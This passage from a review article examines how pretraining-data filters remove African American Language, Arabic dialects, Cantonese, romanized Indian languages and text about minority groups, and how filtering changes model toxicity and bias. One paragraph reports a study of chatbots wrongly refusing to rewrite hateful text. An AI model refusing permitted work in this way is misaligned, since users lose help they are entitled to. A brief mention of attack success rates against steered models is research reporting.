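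This weakens the main experiment a good deal. The test of 16 filters used only pages with an AAL probability of at least 80%, and readers found AAL features in fewer than a third of the C4 texts in that range. If the detector did no better on RedPajama-v2, most of the "AAL" pages were something else, and a filter that gave them low scores may have been correctly rejecting spam. The comparison between corpora has the same problem, because a corpus with less spam will have fewer flagged pages. The detector probably also misses some AAL that doesn't resemble tweets, so the true shares could be higher or lower than the table shows.

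#### Lyrics, imitation and the choice of sources

Even text with real AAL features may not represent how people speak. At least 12% of the flagged documents in C4 shared long phrases with hip hop lyrics. Readers thought that 51% of the C4 texts in which they found AAL features were probably not written by native speakers. Most of those looked machine-written, and the rest included marketing by companies imitating AAL. Together with the table, this suggests that only about a fifth of the flagged C4 documents both contained AAL and were plausibly written by someone who speaks it.

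Removing spam and advertisements that imitate African American Language (AAL) arguably does little harm. It could even help, because a model that learned AAL from fake slang might produce a caricature of it. The case for removing lyrics is weaker, since they are genuine writing even if they are a poor guide to conversation. A filter that rejects pages for informal spelling will also reject pages by real speakers along with the imitations. C4's word list removed many texts that readers considered inappropriate, but it also made every measured AAL feature less common.

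Deas and colleagues ran the filters on conversation transcripts, hip hop lyrics and tweets that were definitely AAL. Eleven of the 16 filters were more likely to keep the transcripts than the lyrics or tweets, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. This suggests that much of the apparent bias is against lyrics and social media style rather than AAL grammar. But the experiment included no transcripts of white speakers, so it can't show whether the filters treat AAL and white speakers' English equally.

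Deas and colleagues conclude that the choice of sources may matter more than filtering. Conversation transcripts are rare on the web, so even a filter that kept them would add few to a corpus. Even the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2 has fewer than three flagged documents per thousand, which supports this view. Turning off every filter would not produce a corpus with much natural AAL. A developer who wanted one would have to seek out the text, ideally with the agreement of the people who wrote or spoke it. Filters can still make a small share far smaller, as the drop from FineWeb to FineWeb-Edu shows.

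### Dialects and scripts outside English

There appears to be no equivalent audit for Arabic dialects, Cantonese, Taiwanese Mandarin, Indian languages in Latin script or regional European varieties. Such an audit would run common filters on comparable texts in two varieties and report how much of each the filters removed. The available evidence comes from developers' reports and studies of related problems.

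#### Arabic

There is more evidence for Arabic than for other languages. *Jais 3* (2026), a report on a family of Arabic language models, describes applying one set of filtering rules to very different collections of text. The rules removed 12% of a collection in several dialects, while rules adjusted for that collection removed 0.8%. The collection consists of machine translations of English conversations, and many of the rejected documents contained material such as drug information, which is repetitive in any variety of Arabic, so the 12% is not a removal rate for dialect itself.

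*Jais 3* describes two errors in filtering Arabic text. Arabic attaches short words such as "and" to the next word, so the developers' list of offensive words allowed for such additions. As a result, it also matched offensive words inside ordinary ones, such as *zabūn* ("customer"). Fixing this recovered 76% of the dialect documents that the list had removed. The second error was in a rule that required common Arabic words but listed them without vowel marks, which are absent from most modern text. The rule rejected 56% of a collection of sayings of the Prophet Muhammad because that text had the marks. The same sayings without them would probably have passed.

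Some developers remove dialects on purpose. In *AQL-Lite*, Boukhalfa, Bouache and Dahmane (2026) kept only documents that a classifier labelled Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written variety. This step cut their corpus from 325 billion to 275 billion tokens, a loss of 15%. An earlier rule required at least 70% of a page's characters to be in Arabic script, which would also exclude Arabic written in Latin letters, a common way of writing dialect online. They warn users not to assume that the model handles dialects well. Their benchmarks mostly test formal Arabic, so good scores don't show how much the filtering hurt the model's handling of dialects.

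Other developers add dialect text by hand. *Jais 2* (2026) describes relaxing several rules to keep more Arabic and adding about 600 million tokens in 17 dialects. The added text is only about 0.1% of the corpus's 624 billion Arabic tokens.

#### Cantonese and Taiwanese Mandarin

The final selection by Cheng and colleagues has only 31,505 Cantonese documents. This shows that Cantonese text is scarce, but not whether the filters removed a larger share of it than of Mandarin text. Testing that would require applying a similar selection to comparable Mandarin pages.

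For their written Chinese data, Cheng and colleagues wanted text from Hong Kong, but 49.1% of their pool in traditional characters was Taiwanese and only 14.8% was from Hong Kong. They deliberately filtered out Taiwanese text and kept documents that were from Hong Kong or regionally neutral. Without this filter, a Hong Kong model would have learned mostly Taiwanese usage. A pipeline that deletes all text in traditional characters, as *ChineseWebText* did, removes both Hong Kong and Taiwanese text.

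Script alone does not reliably identify Taiwanese writing. *Using Contextually Aligned Online Reviews to Measure LLMs' Performance Disparities* (2025) compared hotel-style online reviews by users who gave their location as Taiwan or mainland China.

About a quarter of the Taiwanese samples contained characters outside the traditional set, and 31% of the mainland samples contained characters outside the simplified set. An audit that divided pages by script would therefore put many in the wrong group. Six language models were worse at judging the sentiment of the Taiwanese reviews, but this did not test filters.

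#### Indian languages in Latin script

Many Indians type their languages in Latin letters, for example writing "aap kaise hain" for "how are you?" in Hindi. *The Invisible Gap* (2026) cites a collection of patients' WhatsApp messages in which 83% of the Hindi messages and 73% of the Telugu ones were in Latin script. The share is probably lower on public web pages, so these figures don't show how much Latin-script text a crawl should contain.

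Informally romanized text seems to disappear mostly at language identification. *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (2025) reports that large multilingual corpora leave out most of it, and that Hindi is the only South Asian language mC4 includes in Latin script. The lack of standard spelling makes the languages hard to tell apart, and classifiers have little natural romanized text to learn from.

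#### Regional European varieties

The closest study on European varieties is about finished models. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found that models associated dialect writing with negative traits. For nearly every trait, the bias was stronger than for standard German with artificial spelling errors, so bad spelling alone doesn't explain it. A quality classifier built on a language model could have the same bias, but the study didn't test one.

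The check of FineWeb2's word lists by native speakers, which included Bavarian, comes closer to measuring removal rates. However, each variety had its own list, and the pages were not matched for topic or length. A developer could run a fairer test by putting the same news stories in standard German and in Bavarian through one pipeline and counting how many of each remained.

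## Toxicity filters and text about minority groups

A filter can also treat texts unequally because of the people they mention, regardless of who wrote them. Many toxicity filters look for particular words, so they often remove pages such as a news report on same-sex marriage, which contains the word "sex", or a history of slavery that quotes racial slurs.

### How a filter judges an offensive word

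The simplest toxicity filter is a word list. It removes any sentence or page that contains a listed word, however the word is used. "Queer", for example, is an old insult that many people now use to describe themselves. If it is on the list, the filter removes text that uses it as an insult, a news report that quotes the insult, a woman's description of herself as queer, and a dictionary entry explaining that the word once meant "strange". The filter keeps "people like you shouldn't be allowed near children", which is hateful but contains no offensive word.

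A toxicity classifier learns from texts that people have labelled as toxic or harmless, and gives each new text a probability of being toxic. It can take the rest of the sentence into account, but it also learns which words tend to appear in abuse. Suppose 10% of training comments are toxic, but 40% of those containing "gay" are, because commenters often used it as an insult. The odds of toxicity are 1 to 9 overall and 2 to 3 for comments with the word, so a simple classifier learns to multiply the odds by 6 when the word appears. A wedding announcement that would score 5% without the word scores 24% with it. Adding harmless comments that contain the word to the training data would reduce this effect.

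Neither kind of filter usually knows who is speaking, which can decide whether a reclaimed slur is offensive.

### C4's word list

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a copy made the same way but without the word list. The list was originally meant to keep obscene suggestions out of a search engine's autocomplete. When it wrongly flags text in C4, the filter removes a whole page instead of a single suggestion.

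The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages (7.6%), but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens (21%). The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens and the others about 430. A rule that rejects a page for a single listed word would be expected to remove more of the longer pages. If one word in 10,000 is on the list, a 400-word page has a 96% chance of passing and a 5,000-word page has a 61% chance.

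The team sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Sixteen groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, science, law or politics. The list may still have been right to remove some of the other 69%, since a page about politics can also be abusive.

To find out which groups the list affected most, Dodge and colleagues searched for 22 kinds of identity terms and calculated the pointwise mutual information between each term and removal:

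PMI = log [*P*(term and removed) / (*P*(term) × *P*(removed))]

The value is zero if the list removes pages with the term at the usual rate, and positive if it removes them more often. Words for sexual orientation, including "heterosexual", had the highest values. The team then read a random sample of 50 removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay". About 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages were not offensive or sexual, and several of these were about subjects such as marriage and dating. By this count, the list correctly removed most of the pages, but the sample is small and the true shares could easily be ten points higher or lower.

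According to the audit, the list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. These figures rely on a detector trained on tweets, a kind that Deas and colleagues found unreliable, so some of the removed pages were probably spam.

Dodge and colleagues recommend against using any word list to filter web text. Their evidence supports this for filters that delete a whole page because of one listed word, but it is weaker for filters that delete single sentences or require several matches.

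### Seven filters and the people they remove

Stranisci and Hardmeier, whose review of 55 technical reports appears earlier, also tested seven filters on English pages from an August 2024 crawl. They took five samples of about 103,000 pages each and looked up the gender and origin of the people named in them in Wikidata, a public database. They divided people into "Western" and "post-colonial", and the second group includes minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

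The table shows the share of mentions that each filter removed. The first five are toxicity filters, and the last two are quality filters modelled on GPT-3's.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
| Hatebase, a list of hate terms | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective, a Google classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
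| Dolma's fastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check, a classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Similarity to Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Similarity to pages linked on Reddit | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

Most of the toxicity filters removed women's names more often than men's, but they removed so few names that the overall balance hardly changed. Women accounted for 21.5% of the mentions before filtering and 21.2% after C4's word list was applied. The Reddit-based quality filter raised women's share to 24.7%. In this sample, the shortage of women comes much more from the crawl itself than from any toxicity filter.

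Pornography explains at least part of the gap between men and women. The most common occupation among Western women in the sentences that the toxicity filters removed was pornographic actor, but it isn't among the most common occupations of Western women in the whole sample. The five words from C4's list that matched most often were "dick", "sex", "porn", "ass" and "nude". "Dick" is also a man's name, so the list probably removed some sentences about politicians and actors called Dick.

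The Hatebase matches look even less reliable. The five most common include "slave", "blacks", "married to" and "of white". A filter that treats "married to" as a sign of hate speech will remove ordinary sentences from biographies.

This study covers only individuals listed in Wikidata, who are more often male and Western than people in general. It can't show what happens to text about a group as a whole, such as a report on transgender people's access to health care.

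### Transgender and cisgender mentions

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, studied such mentions in sentences from the same crawl. They ran four toxicity filters and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's prompts and answers for harmful content. These are the shares of sentences that each system flagged:

| System | Cisgender | Transgender | Men | Women |
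|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 48.5% | 76.8% | 47.3% | 61.4% |
| Hatebase | 5.7% | 3.5% | 6.0% | 6.0% |
| Dolma's classifier | 23.0% | 20.5% | 23.5% | 25.5% |
| HateBERT, trained on banned Reddit forums | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | 21.5% | 38.1% | 19.4% | 30.1% |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 31.3% | 43.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (Alibaba) | 43.6% | 68.3% | 42.1% | 56.5% |

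The paper concludes that all the filters and guardrails flag marginalised groups too often. For mentions of transgender people, this is true of the three guardrails but only one of the four filters. Hatebase and Dolma's classifier flagged mentions of transgender people slightly less often than mentions of cisgender people.

The rates are also far too high to describe ordinary text. In the earlier study, C4's list removed only 2% to 4% of mentions. The new rates are much higher because, according to the paper, the team calculated them only from sentences that at least one filter had flagged. This method can produce different rates for two groups that a filter treats alike. Suppose there are 10,000 sentences about each group and C4's list flags 200 in each. Another filter flags 200 different sentences about the first group and 50 about the second. The list would then have flagged 50% of the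 flagged sentences about the first group and 80% of those about the second.

The published rates don't quite fit this description either. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four filters' rates would add up to at least 100%, but for cisgender mentions they add up to 77%. It is unclear what the percentages are shares of, so they shouldn't be read as the chance that a filter removes a sentence about a transgender person.

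C4's list probably removes sentences about transgender people more often in ordinary text, because medical and legal writing about them often uses the word "sex". Measuring the gap would require running the filters on all sentences about each group, including those that no filter flagged.

#### What two readers would keep

The team also had two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and decide whether to remove them. The students would have kept 88.5% of the content the filters flagged and 91.3% of the content the guardrails flagged. One example is a description of a film's characters that mentions a drag queen. Another is a sentence about scraping a wart to examine it, which Dolma's classifier flagged.

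These figures don't mean that 88.5% of what filters remove from a crawl is worth keeping. The team deliberately chose many sentences on which the systems disagreed, which are harder than average. The students agreed with each other on 85% of the sentences, but this is less impressive than it sounds because both kept most of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

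Their kappa was 0.46, which implies a chance agreement of about 72%. Two people who each kept a random 83% of the sentences would agree that often.

Some of the reasons for keeping text are also weak. One student wanted to keep a sentence advertising call girls in Hyderabad because sex workers might otherwise feel unrepresented. The sentence looks like search-engine spam, and many developers would remove it for that reason alone. The case for keeping the 76 sentences that the students valued as practical information is much stronger.

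#### The figures for Central America

The most extreme result was for mentions of Central America, of which C4's list flagged 99.3%, Qwen3Guard 98.7% and Llama Guard 95.9%. Llama Guard flagged 26.2% of mentions of other regions.

The paper doesn't give the number of sentences, but there must be at least 400, because Hatebase flagged 0.2% of them. The minimum is lower for some other regions, such as Eastern Europe, whose percentages are all consistent with a total of just 63.

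Four hundred sentences can still come from very few pages. A single adult site that repeats "Mexican" in hundreds of video titles could produce nearly the whole result for Central America, which includes Mexico in the United Nations regions that the study uses. The paper's confidence intervals would still look narrow in that case because they treat every sentence as independent.

The selection of sentences matters here too. Together, the other three filters flagged at most 8.7% of the Central American mentions. If every sentence had a flag from at least one filter, C4's list must have flagged at least 91.3%, regardless of their content. The selection doesn't explain the high guardrail rates, which would fit a set of mostly pornographic sentences. The sentences probably weren't full of insults, since Dolma's classifier flagged only 8.1%.

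This would be easy to check with the data that Stranisci and colleagues have released, by counting the pages and sites behind the figure, keeping one sentence from each page, and repeating the calculation without the most common trigger word. Until somebody does, the result is poor evidence that filters remove ordinary writing about Central America. The study also covers only English, so it can't show how filters treat Spanish pages from the region.

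### What the filters catch and what they miss

Much of what toxicity filters remove is text that few developers would want. Dodge and colleagues judged most of the "lesbian" and "gay" pages they read to be offensive or sexual. Removing pornography that uses a group's name as a category label could leave a more accurate picture of that group, even with fewer mentions. The audits count mentions, so removing pornography looks the same in their results as removing a support forum or a news report.

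The filters also miss a lot of harmful text. Of the 257,210 sentences that no filter had flagged, the three guardrails classified between 3,921 and 10,800 as unsafe. Many of these classifications concerned privacy, copyright or illegal acts, which the filters weren't designed to detect. But MD-Judge put 2,948 sentences in a category that includes toxic language, which three of the four filters target. The guardrails also make mistakes, so this isn't a count of toxic sentences. Some misses are clear, though, such as an advert for sexual webcam shows that all four filters passed. The advert is explicit in meaning but avoids the usual obscene words.

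Different toxicity classifiers flag different text. In the study by Stranisci and Hardmeier, profanity-check flagged 2,155 sentences and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649, but profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that Dolma's classifier did. A developer who chooses a classifier also chooses a definition of toxicity, perhaps without realising it.

Quality filters are not a substitute for toxicity filters. The Wikipedia-based filter removed 15% of all sentences but only about 10% of those flagged as toxic. The Reddit-based filter removed 45% of all sentences and 31% of the flagged ones. In both cases, deleting the same number of sentences at random would have removed more of the flagged text. Toxic text may often come from long, fluent articles and discussions, which these filters rate higher than product pages.

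### Word lists in other languages

The multilingual corpus mC4, which covers 101 languages, follows C4 in excluding pages that contain listed bad words (Xue, Constant and colleagues, 2020, *mT5*). The list, published by the photo agency Shutterstock, covers more than 25 languages, according to IFTAS, a nonprofit that supports online moderators. Most of mC4's languages therefore probably had no list, and the same filter could be very strict in one language and do nothing in another.

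A filter that uses a word list also has to detect where words begin and end. A program that searches for strings of letters will find an obscene word inside the name of the English town of Scunthorpe, a kind of error that moderators call the Scunthorpe problem. In English, the program can avoid it by matching only whole words between spaces or punctuation marks.

Chinese, Japanese and Thai don't put spaces between words, so this solution isn't available. These examples show what could go wrong if the shorter string were on a list:

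| Language | Listed string | Harmless word that contains it |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 乳 ("breast" or "milk") | 乳制品 ("dairy products") |
| Japanese | エロ ("erotic") | ピエロ ("clown") |
| Thai | หี (an obscene word for the vagina) | หีบ ("chest" or "trunk") |

*UniMax* (2023), a paper on multilingual training, describes an updated version of mC4 whose developers stopped filtering on any listed term that had removed more than 10% of a language's pages. All of these terms were Chinese or Japanese, and they often matched parts of common, harmless words. This change more than doubled the amount of Chinese text in the corpus.

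The 10% rule catches only the worst terms. No Thai term exceeded the limit, but one that wrongly removed 5% of Thai pages would stay on the list. A better solution is to run a word segmenter first and match whole words, so that "dairy products" counts as one word. The segmenter will sometimes split slang in the wrong place, but matching whole words should still cause far fewer errors than matching any string of characters.

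*UniMax* also describes a softer filter that keeps a random 0.1% of pages with listed words. The developers wanted every term to appear at least occasionally in the training data, which could help models recognise toxic text later. Because the choice is random, a harmless page about sexuality is no more likely to be kept than a pornographic one.

Some teams avoid the standard lists or adapt them. *IT5* (2022) describes an Italian model whose developers selected words by hand from the Italian and English lists, removed only the sentences that contained them, and rebuilt the documents from the remaining sentences. This keeps the rest of a medical article that uses one listed word, although the filter can still drop a page if too few sentences remain.

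Filters can also check a page's address instead of its words. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes how the OSCAR project identified adult pages with a blocklist of about 3.7 million addresses, originally compiled to control internet access in schools. This method works in any language and doesn't misclassify pages about dairy products as pornography. But the list includes some social networks because their users can post adult material, so filtering by it would also remove harmless posts.

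### Classifiers in other languages

Most of the labelled examples for training toxicity classifiers are in a few widely spoken languages, so developers often rely on a multilingual model to apply what it learned in one language to others. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) reports that accuracy still varies by language, script and dialect. Classifiers can mistake local idioms, reclaimed slurs and dialect features for abuse, and they can miss abuse that has unusual spelling or mixes two languages.

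Translating a text into English and using an English classifier often works better than classifying the original text. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) compares the two approaches on ten sets of labelled texts and finds that translating first was better in 13 of 16 languages. However, a translation can soften an insult or turn a friendly word into a rude one. Translating a whole web crawl also takes a lot of computation, though a developer could translate only a small sample and use it to train a classifier, as Sabolčec and colleagues did for a quality classifier.

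*Omnilingual MT* (2026) introduces OmniTOX, a toxicity classifier for 1,600 languages. When its developers trained it only on English and Spanish, it had an average ROC AUC of 0.82 in 30 test languages, meaning that on average it had an 82% chance of scoring a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one.

That is a good result for languages with no training examples, but OmniTOX would make a poor filter for a web crawl. Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 pages are toxic, and the scores of toxic and harmless pages follow bell curves of equal width. With an AUC of 0.82, a threshold that removes 5% of the harmless pages catches about 36% of the toxic ones. The filter removes 360 toxic pages and 4,950 harmless ones, so only about 7% of the pages it removes are toxic. OmniTOX's developers built it to check whether machine translations add insults, a task that doesn't require finding a few toxic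 pages among billions.

The causes of false alarms also seem to differ between languages. *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) examines chatbots that wrongly refused to rewrite hateful text in a harmless form. In Spanish, more than 30% of one model's mistaken refusals involved swear words, compared with 2% to 7% in German, Korean and Chinese. These results come from chatbots rather than data filters, but they suggest that correcting how a classifier handles swear words might help much more in Spanish than in Chinese.

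What counts as toxic is often unclear. *GemDetox at TextDetox CLEF 2025* (2025) describes a system for rewriting toxic sentences in 15 languages. Its developers read 150 examples per language and found that this ambiguity caused more errors where much of the text was about politics. A filter with the same weakness could remove angry but legitimate criticism of a government.

### The filter used for Apertus

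The open model family Apertus, from Switzerland, is a rare case where the developers have published a multilingual toxicity filter in detail. *Apertus* (2025) describes separate classifiers for English, Chinese, French, German, Italian, Dutch, Polish, Spanish and Portuguese:

1. Collect texts with scores for five kinds of harm: bias about race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability, plus violence and abuse.
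2. Label a text as toxic if it scores above zero on any of the five. For Chinese, add comments labelled for toxicity related to sexuality.
3. Choose enough non-toxic texts to make up half of the training set.
4. Turn each text into a vector with XLM-RoBERTa, and train a small neural network to predict its label.
5. Score the web pages and remove the 5% with the highest scores in each language.

Four of the five kinds of harm concern social groups. If few of the non-toxic training texts mention those groups, the classifier could do well in training just by recognising the topic, and would then give high toxicity scores to harmless pages about religion or disability. Adding harmless texts about the same groups would make this shortcut less useful. The team has released the classifiers, so outsiders can test for the problem.

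Removing 5% of pages in every language has the same weakness as keeping a fixed share of each language's pages by quality. If only 1% of a language's pages are toxic, at least 80% of the removed pages are harmless, even with a perfect classifier. The team could instead ask native speakers to judge a sample of pages in each language and set the cut-off based on their judgments.

A lot of text also never passes through the filter, because the developers did not apply it to FineWeb-Edu, whose educational classifier they considered selective enough already. That assumption is doubtful because the two quality filters Stranisci and Hardmeier tested kept most toxic sentences, though FineWeb-Edu's classifier was not one of them.

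Apertus trained on text in 1,811 languages, but only nine of them have a toxicity classifier. Russian, Arabic, Japanese and Hindi are not among the nine. The toxicity filter therefore doesn't remove a Russian report on a gay pride march or a Russian forum that calls for attacks on the marchers.

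## Effects on what models can do and how they respond

There are three kinds of evidence that a filter changes a model's behaviour. An ablation is a controlled experiment on two models that differ only in how their training data was filtered, so a consistent difference in their behaviour must come from the filter. A correlation comes from comparing existing models or corpora, which usually differ in many other ways too. An inference is a prediction of what a model will lack, based on the pages the filter removed. For example, C4's word list removed some harmless pages about gay people, so a model trained on C4 may write worse about gay people, but the audit of the list didn't include training a model to test this.

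Controlled experiments provide the best evidence of how filtering affects models, but most of them use English text and models with around a billion parameters, far smaller than the models people normally use.

### What toxicity filters change

In a controlled experiment, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models of 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4. They started from C4 without its word list and removed pages that scored above a chosen threshold on Google's Perspective classifier. They measured how often each model wrote toxic text. They then trained it further on labelled examples and tested how well it recognised toxic text and answered questions. The table shows percentage changes relative to a model trained on unfiltered C4:

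| What the filter removed | Data kept | Toxic output | Recognising toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores above 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Scores above 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Scores above 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Scores above 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Scores above 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
| Pages with a word on C4's list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | Not given |
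| The least toxic pages | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

Removing pages with toxicity scores above 0.5 cut toxic output by about a third and lowered performance at recognising toxicity and answering questions by about 2%. This seems a good trade for a chatbot but a worse one for a model that moderates a forum, since the model that was best at recognising toxicity was trained on the corpus without its *least* toxic pages. The losses in question answering may be due only to having less text to learn from.

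C4's word list did slightly worse than the classifier with a threshold of 0.7. The two reduced toxic output by similar amounts, but the word list removed 50% more data.

Quality filters seemed to increase toxic output. When Longpre and colleagues removed the pages least like Wikipedia and books, question answering improved by 1% to 3% and toxic output rose by 7% to 11%. The toxicity result is doubtful because removing the *highest*-quality pages also raised toxic output, by 10%. The paper also gives two sets of scores for unfiltered C4, such as 3.4 and 3.9 on one toxicity test. The largest increase falls from 11% to about 6% if the other set is used as the baseline.

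Using Perspective both to filter the text and to judge the output could exaggerate the benefits of toxicity filters. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, checked for this with human raters. Their strictest filter removed every C4 page that scored above 0.05, leaving 22% of the pages. When each model continued a harmless prompt 25 times, the chance of at least one toxic continuation fell from 44% to 17%. The raters agreed that filtering made the output less toxic, but most of the text that Perspective still scored as very likely toxic seemed harmless to them. Of the filtered model's outputs that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay".

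This controlled experiment also tested the prediction that toxicity filters make models worse at writing about some groups. It measured loss, the natural logarithm of perplexity, where lower is better. Before toxicity filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors almost equally well. Filtering raised the loss for both, but more for women. Among the ethnic groups tested, text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss before filtering and the largest increase after it.

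The toxicity filters that Welbl and colleagues tested were unusually strict. Their loosest threshold was 0.2, while Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds between 0.3 and 0.9. Their results show that a toxicity filter can harm some groups more than others, but an ordinary filter could do much less harm.

### Whether some toxic text makes later correction easier

Developers usually train a model further after pretraining, to answer questions and avoid abuse, before they release it. The finished model's toxicity therefore matters more than the base model's. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue that a base model pretrained on some toxic text is easier to correct.

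Their explanation concerns how a model stores concepts. A model represents a concept roughly as a direction in a space with many dimensions. It has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions overlap. Li and colleagues define a concept's entanglement as its largest overlap with any other concept:

*E*ᵢ = max |*v*ᵢ · *v*ⱼ|, over all *j* ≠ *i*

Each *v* is a direction vector of length 1. If the directions for "toxic" and "medical" are 60 degrees apart, their overlap is 0.5, and moving the model one unit away from toxicity also moves it half a unit away from medicine. In a tiny artificial model, concepts that were rare in the training data overlapped more, and adding examples of them reduced the overlap.

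For the main experiment, they trained models of about a billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4 text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from the toxic direction as it writes. Fine-tuning trains it on good answers, and preference training uses pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity scores from 0 to 100 on prompts that mostly concern minority groups, with the loss on ordinary web text in brackets:

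| Correction | C4 only | C4 with 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 (2.60) | 49.5 (2.62) |
| Asking the model to be respectful | 32.1 (2.62) | 29.1 (2.62) |
| Weak steering | 36.3 (2.63) | 16.3 (2.65) |
| Strong steering | 19.8 (2.88) | 2.6 (3.23) |
| Fine-tuning | 39.3 (2.68) | 37.6 (2.71) |
| Preference training | 38.9 (2.71) | 27.5 (2.73) |

The model trained with 4chan text started out more toxic than the C4-only model but was less toxic after every correction, though the gain from ordinary fine-tuning was small. With weak steering, it was less toxic than the C4-only model with strong steering and lost much less of its general ability. Most of the benefits shrank when 4chan text made up more than roughly 10% to 15% of the training data.

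The same paper reports that the 4chan model resisted attacks better than the C4-only model. With strong steering, attackers got harmful answers to 38.5% of 200 prompts from the 4chan model, compared with 46% from the C4-only model. The difference of 15 prompts could be due to chance.

A bigger weakness is that 4chan differs from C4 in more than toxicity. It consists of short, informal arguments, which are relatively rare in C4. The experiment didn't include a model trained on C4 plus a politer forum, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from the toxicity. Even if toxicity is the cause, the result supports keeping a known amount of toxic text and correcting the model afterwards, but not releasing a base model trained on an unfiltered crawl.

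The result may not apply to other kinds of unwanted text. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes models trained on data with medical text removed, then taught to refuse medical questions. Removing individual medical tokens made refusal easier to teach, while removing whole documents made it harder. The paper suggests that a model trained with individual tokens removed only has to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. Toxicity is harder to separate this way because the words used in abuse also appear in harmless text.

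Later training can also cancel a filter's effect. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports controlled experiments that filtered discussions of AI out of the training text. The difference between the filtered and unfiltered models largely disappeared after post-training. Current models get much more post-training than those Li and colleagues tested, so the advantage of the 4chan text might not last either.

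#### Stereotypes and rewriting

A model can stop using slurs and still prefer stereotyped sentences. Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) tested whether toxic training text contributes to this preference in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*. They trained small models related to BERT on a corpus of about 100 million words, in which 3.4% of sentences were toxic or hateful. They measured how often each model preferred a stereotyped sentence to one that reversed the stereotype.

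Deleting the toxic sentences reduced this bias considerably and made the model slightly worse at grammar and general knowledge. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences caused a similar loss of ability but a smaller drop in bias. This control separates the effect of removing toxicity from the effect of having less text, which the experiments on C4 didn't do. But the models were tiny, and the team reported runs with different random seeds only for another part of the study.

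Rewriting toxic sentences would keep the information in them. When Trhlik and colleagues had a large language model do this, the trained model's ability improved slightly but its bias fell only a little, perhaps because the rewritten sentences carried the larger model's own biases. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports that a different rewriting method substantially reduced toxic output with almost no loss on other tasks. The two findings are compatible because the first concerns stereotypes and the second concerns toxic output, and rewriting might remove the insult from a sentence but keep the stereotype.

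### Training on junk

No published experiment appears to vary the amount of real search-engine spam in a corpus and measure the effect on the model. The closest controlled experiment is by Mohri and colleagues, who added artificial junk to 670 million tokens of unfiltered web text. The junk was either random strings drawn from 10,000 invented words or real web pages with their words in random order.

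The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did worse with either shuffled pages or random strings in its training data. A model with 330 million parameters eventually did better with the shuffled pages, even when they outnumbered the normal text several times over. Shuffled text still contains some information. For example, a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. The random strings contain nothing to learn, but they did less harm as the models got larger.

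This suggests that a large model can learn to treat junk separately from normal text, but can do so only after processing enough of a document to recognise which kind it is. The shuffled pages gave no advantage in predicting a document's first token, when there is no earlier text to indicate whether the rest will make sense. By inference, a base model trained on a lot of Chinese spam might continue a short, ambiguous Chinese prompt as an advert but handle a long news article well.

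Real spam differs from this junk in ways that could make it more harmful. The copied text on a doorway page is harder to recognise than random strings. Spammers also repeat the same phrases across thousands of pages, but a small random sample of the web contains few of these near-copies. The tests measured how well models predicted clean English text, which would reveal little about whether the models promote casinos when they write in Chinese. GPT-4o's trouble with spam phrases is not direct evidence about this either, because it may come from seeing those phrases too rarely in training.

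Mohri and colleagues expect the most harm from text that looks reliable but is false. They searched the crawl for pages relevant to exam questions in four subjects and had a language model judge whether each page supported the correct answer. In astronomy, they found an average of 2.03 pages per question that supported the answer and 0.14 that contradicted it. This result is reassuring about well-known facts, but it doesn't cover the kinds of claims spammers make about gambling or medicines.

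Even if junk text does no lasting harm, developers still pay to train on it. For a pool of 240 trillion tokens, the study estimates that models trained on unfiltered text would overtake those trained on text filtered by a common set of English rules at about 10³⁰ computing operations, around 2,000 times its estimate for the largest training runs so far. Filtering still helps when the training budget is fixed. In *TBDFiltering* (2026), models trained on 172 billion filtered tokens did better on eight tests than models trained on the same number of randomly chosen tokens.

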